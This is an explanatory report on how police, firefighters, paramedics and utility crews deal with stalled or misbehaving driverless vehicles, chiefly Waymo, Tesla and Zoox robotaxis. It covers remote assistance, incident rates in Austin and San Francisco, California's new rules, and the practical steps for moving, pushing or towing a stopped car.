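# How emergency services and utilities handle malfunctioning autonomous systems, and who pays

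## How a driverless vehicle fails and who is left to deal with it

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it are called an automated driving system. Most driverless vehicles that carry passengers are robotaxis, which people hail through a phone app, and the company that runs them is called the operator. When a robotaxi stops in the wrong street or drives into a fire scene, police officers, firefighters, paramedics or utility crews usually have to deal with it first. They do not own the vehicle and have no ordinary way to drive it away. Delivery robots and drones cause similar trouble, but most of the evidence is about robotaxis.

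Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that it was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities at the start of September. The forecasting site FutureSearch counted 15 by late October and, citing Waymo's November recall filings, puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than in February. The ride figure is probably too low, because Waymo has repeated it since March while its weekly driverless mileage has grown by about half since the spring. FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week.

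The vehicles are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, but only a few dozen in Denver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data for September showing about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in California. That is more than half the national total on any of these estimates, which largely explains why so much of what follows happened there.

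### What happens when the software cannot go on

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how their remote staff work. Their replies, read beside California's definitions, give the usual sequence.

A failure begins when the vehicle meets something its software cannot resolve with confidence, such as cones across a lane that its map shows as open, and asks a remote assistant for help. The assistant is a person in an operations centre who can give the vehicle information or a new goal but does not steer it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. Waymo's assistants handle queries ranging from whether a car is clean to how it might get around an obstacle, according to the company's reply to Markey. The software keeps driving while it waits,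 settles most queries before anyone answers, and can reject the answers it gets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. That ratio is workable as long as the queries are brief and do not all arrive together.

If the advice does not help, or the connection drops, the vehicle gives up the trip as a fallback and tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rule text the state's Department of Motor Vehicles circulated before adopting it in April, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In practice, the vehicle pulls over. An Aurora truck that gets no reply from its remote assistant is supposed to leave the freeway on its own, and Zoox, Amazon's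 robotaxi company, says its vehicles can pull over automatically without a connection.

Some faults prevent a vehicle from completing its fallback. Operators in California must therefore also describe a "failure mitigation strategy", which brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in these cases, possibly in the middle of a lane.

California uses the term "vehicle immobilization" when a driverless vehicle has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it. At Waymo, the Event Response Team handles these cases. Its members are senior remote staff who all work in the United States, and they talk to the police and arrange towing. A technician or tow truck then has to reach the vehicle through any traffic it has caused.

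"Minimal risk" here means minimal risk of a crash. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone and its passengers can usually get out, so a stop that blocks the only open lane of a street can count as a success, even if it delays an ambulance. A human driver who stopped in the same spot could reverse a few feet, mount the kerb or hand an officer the keys, but an empty car has nobody inside to do this. The DMV has recognised the problem in its new reporting rules. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), operators must now state for each immobilization whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an active emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks.

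Engineers have a reason to prefer a car that stays put. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' driverless unit. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit and never resumed driverless service. A car that stays stopped seems safer by comparison, and the people burdened by its caution are mostly elsewhere.

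### Advice and remote control

Whether anyone can move a stuck car from a distance depends on whether its operator uses remote driving or only remote assistance. In remote driving, a person elsewhere works the steering and accelerator in real time. In remote assistance, that person can only propose a path, and the car's software does the driving. The industry insists on this distinction, but outsiders often miss it. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not go forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's (2026) account of Tesla's crash reports. If the employee had only been able to propose that path, the software should have rejected it.

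A 2024 video shows such a refusal by Waymo's software, which held off on taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the safeguard can fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

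Tesla treats remote driving as a last resort. Its staff may take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and may not exceed 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox don't allow remote driving. Waymo doesn't either, but it has built a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

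The main argument against remote driving is delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and operators disclosed average one-way lags of about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla has reported two more crashes with a remote driver in control, one into a construction barricade at 9 mph and one in Houston. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the three crashes, because all seven companies declined to say how often their remote staff step in.

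If remote staff can advise a driverless vehicle but not drive it, someone has to go to it in person when its software fails or rejects their advice.

### How vehicles get in the way

In a July letter to developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, described "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that these were rare edge cases. Its list groups together failures that leave crews with quite different jobs.

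When a driverless vehicle enters an emergency scene, its software has either missed the signs of the emergency or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. The crew needs the vehicle to stop or, preferably, stay away. Similar failures happen at roadworks. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

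A vehicle that stops in a responder's path creates the opposite problem because the crew needs it to move. In the best-known example, a Waymo car stalled partway through a U-turn in Austin in March 2026 and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

Vehicles also fail to follow directions. The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. An officer's hand signal poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because the software has to recognize that the signal temporarily overrides the lights and lane markings.

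A road closure can trap a driverless vehicle that is working properly. If police tape off a block with a robotaxi inside and leave no lawful exit, the car stays where it is. Aurora cites an unusual road closure as a situation where a truck would benefit from human judgment. California officials can now send an operator an emergency geofencing message requiring its vehicles to leave or avoid a defined area, but a trapped vehicle may have no lawful way to leave.

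Because outages originate outside the vehicles, they can stop many at once, as happened to Waymo when a blackout put out San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025. People can also stop vehicles deliberately. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If an operator makes its cars quicker to stop at cones and flashing lights, fewer should drive into fire scenes, but more will probably end up stopped in the road outside.

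### Who can do what to the vehicle

Regulators decide whether and where the vehicles run. NHTSA collects crash reports and oversees recalls, including Waymo's recall this year of 3,871 vehicles after its cars had driven into freeway work zones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* noted in July that the agency had opened no formal investigation into blocked ambulances, and that it was unclear how it would punish a company for conduct that can put a human driver in jail.

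In California, the DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also limit an operator's fleet size, hours, area or road types, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Cities have much less say, although the streets and most of the emergency crews belong to them. When San Francisco's transportation authority wanted to stop Waymo's commercial expansion in January 2023, it had to send a written request to the commission.

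The operator has the most direct control over the vehicles. It can change the software, order the fleet out of a district or withdraw it from a class of road, as Waymo did with freeways in every market after the California ban. California's new rules require the operator's remote assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow a first responder's instructions. None of these measures will move a car that has already stopped and whose software will not resume driving.

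The operator needs people nearby to do that, but it has not always had to provide them. In August, Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the law did not require companies to send help to the scene, which could leave local crews to deal with the problem. Conklin was writing for the association of California cities that backed the bill, which became law on 30 September. The new law defines a local incident technician as someone who goes to the scene on the operator's behalf and whose services may include towing, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Tow firms have the equipment to remove a disabled car, but an unfamiliar electric vehicle with no driver is awkward to tow. According to GovBuddy's summary of the law, *SB 1246* (2026), operators must give towing providers training and written guidance.

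Dispatchers hear about a stuck vehicle from a 911 caller or from the crew behind it. They can telephone the operator and, in California, send a geofencing message, but they cannot control the vehicle themselves. Police officers can close the street, direct traffic and, with the operator's cooperation, get in and drive, which is how the car in Austin finally moved. They can also write the operator a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation, though the notice has no set penalty. Firefighters and paramedics may give an operator the same emergency directions as the police, but they seldom have time for a phone call, and the ambulance in Austin took another route.

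Utility crews are in the weakest position to direct a driverless vehicle. In California, only an "emergency response official" can issue emergency directions. Under the DMV's text, that term includes dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, with first responders defined as law enforcement, fire and emergency medical personnel. The term could cover others, but the text does not name the people who repair power lines or gas mains. If a robotaxi is rolling towards a live cable on the ground, the crew may have to ask the police or a dispatcher to send an order to the operator.

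## How often emergency services are obstructed

Fire departments, city offices, journalists and operators keep separate tallies of driverless vehicles getting in the way, and an incident in one tally may be missing from the others. A good measure would need a fixed definition of an incident, a start and end time for each one, and a denominator. Dividing by miles driven allows comparisons between operators or years, though calculating that rate takes some guesswork. A fire chief might prefer the share of emergency runs delayed by a driverless car, but the records from San Francisco and Austin don't contain enough information to calculate it.

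### What firefighters write down

In June 2022, a fire engine was heading south on Bryant Street in San Francisco when a Cruise car came through a stop sign towards it. According to the San Francisco Fire Department report, the engine's driver drove on cautiously until the car stopped in the intersection, then continued to the emergency. The officer who wrote the report thought the stopped car would have been a danger if more engines had been coming.

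The department filed this on its general form for an "unusual occurrence". By early August 2023, crews had written about 55 such reports on driverless cars, most of them since May. In June, the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports. Cruise and Waymo were expanding their operations, which probably explains much of the rise, but the new name may also have prompted crews to report incidents they would previously have left unreported.

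The incidents varied in seriousness. The engine on Bryant Street got through. On narrow Julian Avenue, a stopped Waymo car blocked a fire department vehicle on its way to a medical emergency, and the crew had to back up and go around the block. This delayed them by four minutes, according to department records cited by The Frisc. Counting incidents gives both cases the same weight, although only the second has a known delay.

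The fire department still collects these reports. Its spokesperson in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias, put the number at 31. An officer writes each report and sends it to a deputy chief, who gathers them and meets with the companies. Elias did not say what period the 31 reports cover, so comparing them with the 55 from 2023 would not show that obstructions have become less frequent.

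Some obstructions are probably never reported to the deputy chief. Elias said crews drive around a blocking Waymo when there is room, and a crew that loses ten seconds has little reason to report it. Firefighters can also report a blockage by scanning a QR code on the car, though Elias said this works only some of the time. If they only scan the code, the operator may have a record that the department lacks.

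The magazine Fast Company obtained data from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) draws on that reporting to argue that driverless cars are draining city resources "at an alarming rate". A traffic centre has reason to log a blocked street whether or not the car is holding up an ambulance, so its data are better for measuring the general burden on the city than the obstruction of emergencies.

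### What counts as an incident

Austin publishes an online log of autonomous vehicle incidents. Transportation staff compile it from other city departments and from requests to 3-1-1, the city's non-emergency line, and update it most Mondays, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. They do not validate the reports, and they leave out incidents described only on social media. The log covers every operator in the city, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, which all now carry passengers there.

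By the end of April 2026, the log held 248 incidents dating back to 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle. They include collisions, near misses, stalled vehicles and cars that ignored police directions. When the total stood at 231, the Dallas Observer found that nearly a third were labeled "safety issue", which could mean almost anything. Of the categories reporters have described, only ignoring police directions clearly concerns emergency services.

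Of the 19 early entries in the city's log, from July to early September 2023, residents filed eight, firefighters seven and police officers four. Most of the residents complained about streams of Cruise cars on quiet streets. On a fairly generous reading, seven of the 19 describe interference with an emergency or with officers directing traffic. In one of those seven, an officer complained that cars disobeyed hand signals almost nightly during events at an arena near the university, so that single entry may cover dozens of incidents.

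Crash records give a rough idea of how many incidents the city misses. Austin recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) found fewer than two dozen for the same year in federal data, which operators are legally required to supply. The city may therefore have logged as few as one in ten. Some of the others were presumably minor scrapes, but a car that delays an ambulance for a minute is even less likely to be recorded, and operators don't have to report the delay on any federal form.

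Even a well-documented incident can be hard to count. On the night of Austin's mass shooting, 1 March 2026, a police officer cleared a Waymo car that had blocked an ambulance in less than two minutes, and the city's emergency medical service said the blockage did not significantly affect patient care. A bystander's video made this blockage famous. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved at the cars for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff, the Chronicle reported from a council committee meeting in April.

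That night could count as one incident, two, or as many as six if each vehicle counts separately. The second blockage may well have been worse, but a tally of cars that responders had to drive would omit it, because remote staff eventually got the cars in that blockage moving.

Incidents also cluster on nights when the streets are busiest. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) counted 19 reports about Waymo by December 2024. Police filed three of them on a single day, when the city was hosting a big college football game on the same weekend as Formula 1. One car drove past security near the game, and another blocked an escorted bus at an intersection. A per-mile average over the whole year doesn't show such spikes, so it may mislead a dispatcher who has to staff for them.

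CNN found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars in police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). Some involved flooded streets or dead pets rather than blocked responders. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may be true, but most rides never come near an emergency, so the total number of rides is little help in judging how the cars behave when they do.

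Using a much stricter test, TechCrunch identified in March 2026 at least six emergencies in which first responders had taken control of Waymo vehicles and moved them out of traffic. In one, quoted in Briefly's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, the highway patrol was turning traffic around because of a fire near Redwood City in August. A Waymo employee said "our car is not able to turn around" and wanted officers to drive it away and find transport for the passenger. A highway patrol officer eventually drove the car to safety.

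Cases like that leave little doubt about what happened, because a public employee took the wheel. But six is a minimum, since journalists can count only the cases they find. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes another, which came to light in June when body-camera video showed a Dallas County deputy constable driving an empty Waymo out of the way of crews at a fatal gas explosion. The count also excludes every car that a crew drove around, a tow truck removed or remote staff got moving.

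Calls about passengers make it even less clear what counts as obstruction, because they take up responders' time but usually obstruct no one. Austin recorded 99 calls about people asleep in the cars during Waymo's first nine months of service there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

### Working out a rate

Austin is the best place to try to estimate incidents per mile, because the city publishes its incidents and Waymo publishes its local mileage. Waymo reports 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2026. The city's count of 248 incidents ends in late April, so the estimate should exclude miles driven after that.

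Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) reported in April that Waymo's 300 Austin cars had driven 10.7 million miles. That figure probably runs only to the end of 2025, because the mileage on Waymo's safety page still ended there in March. If so, the cars drove about 10.4 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 400,000 a week. At a steady pace, they would have reached about 17.6 million by the end of April, and the 248 reports would amount to about 14 per million miles. If the 10.7 million figure was current in April, the rate would be 23 per million miles.

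Neither number measures how often Waymo obstructs emergencies, because the 248 reports include other companies' cars, whose miles are missing from the calculation, and many of the reports have nothing to do with emergencies. If the share concerning emergency work or police traffic control were the same as in the 2023 entries, it would be about 91 of the 248, and the rate would fall to about five. That is a big assumption to rest on 19 old entries about a different company, but the rate should almost certainly be corrected downward.

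San Francisco's fire reports imply a much lower rate. Waymo had driven 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area by the end of June, so 31 reports come to about 0.4 per million miles. This is too low if the reports cover only the past year or two. The mileage also includes many miles outside the city, where the department's crews would not have met the cars.

The TechCrunch cases produce the lowest rate of all, at one per 45 million miles nationally.

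| What counts as an incident | Incidents | Waymo's driverless miles | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report to Austin about any operator | 248 | about 17.6 million | 14 |
| Reports to Austin about emergency work or police traffic control, assuming the 2023 mixture | about 91 | about 17.6 million | 5 |
| San Francisco Fire Department reports, period unknown | 31 | 82.4 million | 0.4 |
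| Emergencies in which a responder moved the car, found by TechCrunch | at least 6 | 271.3 million | 0.02 |

The highest rate is more than 600 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from differences in definitions and in who counted the incidents, so any of these rates means almost nothing without its definition. For interference with emergency work, 0.4 to five incidents per million miles seems the most reasonable range. At the mileage Waymo was driving in Austin in the first half of 2026, that would be between one incident every six or seven weeks and two a week.

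None of these rates measures how long an obstruction lasts. Ten cars that each hold up an engine for 20 seconds do less harm than one that blocks it for ten minutes, but they produce a rate ten times as high. On the Fourth of July in San Francisco, several Waymo cars ran out of battery in gridlocked traffic, and tow trucks could not reach them. The city's emergency management department said the cars were in the way for two hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Each of those cars adds no more to a count of incidents than the car on Bryant Street did.

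### Whether the problem is getting worse

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that responders had begun "having to be the ones to physically move" autonomous cars, and warned that the frequency of these calls was becoming a public safety issue, according to Futurism. In Austin, police lieutenant William White told the April meeting that since July 2023 officers had noticed that the cars struggled to follow people directing traffic, and that the cars still obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

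Waymo disagrees about the trend. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp told the New York Times, in an article that The Star carried, that the rate of "edge cases" was falling as the company expanded. The industry uses that term for unusual situations that a vehicle's software was not prepared for. Karp gave no figures.

Judging by Austin's log, both sides could be right. The total number of reports rose from 230 in early March to 248 at the end of April, or about ten a month, up from an average of about seven over the previous 32 months. But Waymo's cars probably drove around three million miles in those eight weeks, which makes about six reports per million miles, less than half the long-run rate of 14.

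The fall in the rate per mile may be exaggerated. The long-run rate includes complaints about Cruise but none of Cruise's miles, which inflates it. Eighteen reports are also a small sample, and officers may have tired of reporting the same failure. Still, a fleet growing this quickly would be likely to generate more reports. Waymo had about 700 cars early in 2025 and nearly 4,000 by August 2026. If each car had become half as likely to obstruct emergency crews over that time, the crews would still have faced nearly three times as many incidents.

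A falling rate helps a fire department little unless it falls faster than the fleet grows. The rate is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the software is improving, and Austin's figures are mildly encouraging on that question. They do not show whether the incidents have become shorter or less dangerous, and one incident at a fire scene could matter more than a dozen stalls on empty streets. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo car entered an Austin fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck there once the hose filled with pressurised water.

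### Whether human drivers are any better

Human drivers also block ambulances and ignore police officers, so a fair comparison would need the rate at which they do so. The available comparisons cover only crashes. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, compared with fewer than two dozen involving self-driving cars in Austin. Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

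This is good evidence that the cars are safer in ordinary traffic, but it is very little evidence about obstruction, because a car can block a fire engine without crashing. Elias described engines nose to nose with a Waymo that had stopped in response to the siren. A human driver might also panic and stop, but a firefighter can usually persuade them to move.

A useful study would compare how often autonomous and human-driven vehicles delay fire crews, adjusted for how many of each are on the road, perhaps by reviewing dashboard video from fire engines. It would also have to record how long each vehicle took to clear the way, because human drivers might block engines more often but for much less time. Without such a study, it remains unproven whether autonomous vehicles obstruct emergency services more or less than human drivers do.

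### What operators must report from July 2028

California will start to fill some of these gaps on 1 July 2028, when SB 1246, the law on local incident technicians, takes effect. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, operators will have to record how long their technicians take to respond. They must also record how they responded to immobilizations, obstructions, crashes, emergency events, fleetwide failures and requests from emergency officials. They will send these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV will publish summary statistics for each operator.

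The most valuable addition will probably be the cases operators resolve themselves. If remote staff free a car before anyone dials 911, the city may never learn about the stop, but the operator knows that it happened and when the car moved again. The response times should also provide the first systematic evidence of how long crews wait for help. The DMV's April 2026 rules already require operators to report whether an immobilized car blocked an emergency vehicle, so the two sets of records could eventually show how often stopped cars affect emergencies and how long operators take to deal with the cars.

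Much will depend on details that the law leaves to the DMV. The law does not define an obstruction, so one operator could count every car that makes a fire engine swerve while another counts only those that need a technician, and the company that reported more fully would look worse. The section on records does not mention mileage, which the DMV would need to calculate a rate. The law also requires only summary statistics, which might not distinguish a blocked ambulance from a blocked driveway.

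Operators can also record only the incidents they know about. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told the New York Times that the cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble and so do not alert anyone. If a car drives slowly into a fire scene that its software classifies as ordinary traffic, there may be no record unless a firefighter reports it. Fire departments would therefore need to keep writing their own reports after 2028, preferably with the time and the vehicle's number, so that someone can check the operators' figures against them.

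## Moving one stopped vehicle

A crew that finds a robotaxi blocking its way has to work out whose it is, who is inside and whether it might drive off before choosing how to clear the road. Operators describe the steps in first responder interaction plans, which are also used for training. The plans follow much the same order, but their details differ enough that a crew used to one company's car can make mistakes with another's.

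### Before anyone moves the car

The crew needs the operator's name first, because each company has its own emergency number and way of releasing the controls. In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page listed 18 plans from 16 companies.

Waymo's white Jaguars carry the company's name and a blue band around the roof sensors. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a QR code next to each side mirror connects a responder's phone to the company's hotline. Tesla's robotaxis have a QR code in a corner of the windscreen, but it opens the *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual of more than 20 pages, instead of calling a hotline. The vehicle in Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) looks the same at both ends and can set off in either direction, so it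 isn't safe to stand at either end. Callers should have the licence plate and location ready so that the person answering can find the vehicle in the fleet.

Next, the crew looks through the windows for passengers and asks the operator to confirm what it sees. Zoox asks responders to treat anyone inside as a rider who cannot speak for the company. Someone has to get any passenger out before a tow truck takes the car, and may then have to find them another ride. If a remote assistant can't tell what condition a sleeping rider is in, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a potential heart attack, Transport Topics reported.

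The crew then has to make sure the car stays still, because a robotaxi's self-driving system may still be active after it stops. Tesla's system stays active while the car is parked or idle. A Tesla's hazard lights flash at about twice the normal speed when the system is off, and at normal speed when the car is picking up or dropping off a passenger. A Waymo's hazard lights come on whenever the car has parked, pulled over or stopped for a long time, so a crew can't tell from them whether it is about to leave. Zoox vehicles have a separate set of lights that are green when the vehicle is driving itself. When it isn't, the lights are orange, purple or off.

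The simplest precaution is to open a door, because Waymo's and Tesla's cars are designed not to drive themselves with one open. If the door is unlocked, the crew can do this before the company answers the phone. If it is locked, Waymo advises asking its staff to unlock it, or breaking a window if the crew needs to get in at once. A Tesla should also stop if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. Tesla recommends "caging" the car too, which means putting obstacles on all four sides where its cameras can see them. A crew that cannot reach the company should cage the car before touching it. All three companies advise putting chocks against the wheels.

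Firefighters can go further and cut the power, but this makes the car harder to move. Waymo's Jaguar needs its 12-volt supply to come out of Park, and a Tesla needs low-voltage power to enter Tow Mode, which lets the wheels turn. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), cutting low-voltage power to the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, also disables its outside microphones and speakers, so a crew talking to Tesla through the car would lose the connection. Unless there has been a fire or a crash, a crew that wants to clear the road should probably leave the power on.

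If the operator offers to drive the car away remotely, someone first has to shut the open door and move everyone back.

### Reaching someone who can release it

A crew can speak to the operator by phone or through the car. Waymo staff call in to the car when someone presses a disengage button on the steering wheel. Zoox vehicles have two-way audio on the outside of their doors. A Tesla Model Y that detects a police car behind it with lights and siren on is supposed to pull over, lower its front windows and open a voice link. If the link fails, Tesla provides two phone numbers, one for first responders and one for general roadside assistance. Several steps in Tesla's plan have crews call the general number and ask for robotaxi support, which may add a transfer that the first-responder number would avoid.

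Since July 2026, California has required operators to answer calls by either route within 30 seconds. The law, reproduced with SB 1246 on GovBuddy, requires operators to run a free emergency phone line whenever their vehicles are on public roads. Each robotaxi also needs a voice device through which a nearby official can reach a person. Whoever answers must know what the vehicle is doing, so an ordinary call centre would not comply. Heavy trucks don't need the voice device, but their operators must still run the phone line.

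Emergency officials had complained that it could take up to three minutes to reach a Waymo remote agent, according to a WIRED report quoted by the forum user fubarx. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, the wait reached 53 minutes.

The person who answers must also be able to do something about the car. The law gives that person three override powers:

- immobilise the vehicle
- let an emergency response official move it
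- make it move as the official directs

The statute joins these powers with "or". Legislators presumably meant that an official should get whichever power the emergency requires, but an operator could argue that providing one is enough. Waymo's remote staff do not steer, so they can make a car move as directed only if its software accepts the route they suggest. If the software rejects the route, Waymo can still comply by handing over the controls.

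California also requires that police and firefighters have access in an emergency to a vehicle's on-board override, if it has one. Paramedics count as emergency response officials and can call the line, but the override provision doesn't cover them, so an ambulance crew may need to find a police officer or firefighter to drive the vehicle. The law also doesn't explicitly require the override to work without the company's help. Under both Waymo's and Tesla's plans, a responder can drive the car only after a remote employee releases it.

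Before acting on a request, the employee checks who is asking. Waymo wants the caller's name and agency, and may ask for proof of identity. Tesla requires a uniformed responder to be ready to show a badge to a camera on the pillar behind the front door. The check takes time, but without it the employee could act on a request from anyone who phoned.

### Letting the operator move it

Asking the operator to move the car is usually the best first step, because nobody in the crew has to get in or learn the controls, and they can go back to the emergency. Tesla tells responders to try this before anything else when a car is in a dangerous position, and its staff can drive the car remotely at low speed. Zoox's remote staff can play a recording through the vehicle's speakers to warn people that it is about to move.

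The blackout gives some idea of how often remote assistance works. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car needed outside help to continue. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. This figure probably overstates the success of remote assistance, because Waymo acknowledges that the count includes stops for congestion and other routine causes, and that some of the cars may not have needed the help they got. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and first responders handled at least two of those.

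A crew can lose minutes waiting for a remote assistant who cannot get the car moving. The software may reject every route the assistant offers, especially if the only way out is against traffic. If the car loses its phone signal, the assistant cannot help at all. The officer on the line should ask early whether the car can leave by itself, and request manual control if the answer is no or the assistant isn't sure.

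### Driving it

A police officer in the driver's seat can drive the car where its software will not, such as the wrong way along a closed road. On a Waymo, the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not work from inside the car until it is in manual mode. The officer asks the remote employee to authorise manual mode and then tries to change gear. If the gears respond, the software is no longer driving.

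To move a Tesla Model Y, the driver presses the brake pedal to wake the car, then selects a gear on the touchscreen or overhead console. Tesla suggests that responders who have never driven one learn the controls beforehand, which is sensible but little help to an officer who first encounters the car at a fire. Nobody can drive the car if its airbags have deployed.

Driving the vehicle also takes a trained person away from the emergency. Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, complained in March 2026 that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. According to Landymore's *Emergency Responders Say They’re Now Unpaid “Roadside Assistance” for Confused Waymos*, Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to move the cars and that the company did not want this to become the default. An Austin Fire Department official quoted in Axios' *Texas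 Testbed* (2026) wanted rules giving responders more authority to "take control" of the vehicles.

The two cities' requests are compatible, because a fire department can want the power to move a car that is blocking a hydrant without wanting to move every robotaxi that stalls.

### Pushing it in neutral

Pushing suits a car that has power but will not drive, and nobody has to learn the controls. The operator first has to release the wheels. Tesla warns that pushing its car when it is not in Neutral or Tow Mode can overheat the motor, and can shock someone if electrical parts are exposed. Tow Mode also turns off if the car rolls faster than 5 mph or loses low-voltage power, and the parking brake comes on shortly after the horn sounds.

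Steering is another difficulty. Someone can sit in a Model Y and steer while others push, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel. Tesla's instructions, quoted by Gizmodo, are to turn the front tyres by hand. That may be practical for straightening a car beside the kerb, but not for getting it round a corner while ambulances wait.

Zoox's vehicle is harder still to push, because even company staff on the scene cannot release its electronic parking brake. If no one from the support team is available, Zoox allows responders to shove it with push bumpers, the reinforced bars on the front of some police cars, and accepts that this may damage the vehicle's sensors.

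### Towing it

A tow truck can remove a car that has lost power or crashed, and once it arrives the crew can leave the job to the tow driver. But the truck has to get through any traffic the car has caused, and an ordinary tow truck may not be suitable, since Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all recommend a flatbed.

Waymo warns of serious damage if its Jaguar is towed with wheels on the road. When the wheels of Tesla's car spin, the rear motor generates electricity, which can overheat the components around the motor and, in rare cases, set them on fire. Zoox's vehicle weighs 5,842 pounds, and its towing instructions have nine steps. The tow crew has to attach straps to the control arms behind the wheels, put skates under all four tyres because the brake stays on, and winch the vehicle aboard in a straight line.

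Few crews could follow that procedure with an ambulance waiting. Under Waymo's guide, responders who cannot contact the company in an emergency should instead use "appropriate means" to get the car off the road, even though this will probably damage its sensors. Tesla is stricter. If its staff can't turn on Tow Mode, the crew must use dollies or skates to keep the car's wheels from turning.

### Going round it

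An ambulance crew may do best to leave the car where it is and take another route. This requires nobody's permission, and if there is a parallel street, it may be quicker than making a call. The ambulance driver should still report the car, because the next ambulance may have no other route or may not know the street is blocked. A fire engine can't use this option if it needs the space the car occupies.

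When a short detour is available, the most sensible option is for the crew to take it and leave the car to a dispatcher or police officer. When there is no way past, it makes sense to ask for the car to be moved remotely and for access to its controls in the same call, so that the officer can get in while the remote assistant is still trying to move it.

### When there is no steering wheel

An officer cannot simply get in and drive Zoox's vehicle or Tesla's Cybercab, which removes the most flexible of these choices. As a partial substitute, Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* allows a uniformed responder who shows identification to request control and move the car a short distance. Tesla's support staff unlock a joystick on the touchscreen for this, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*.

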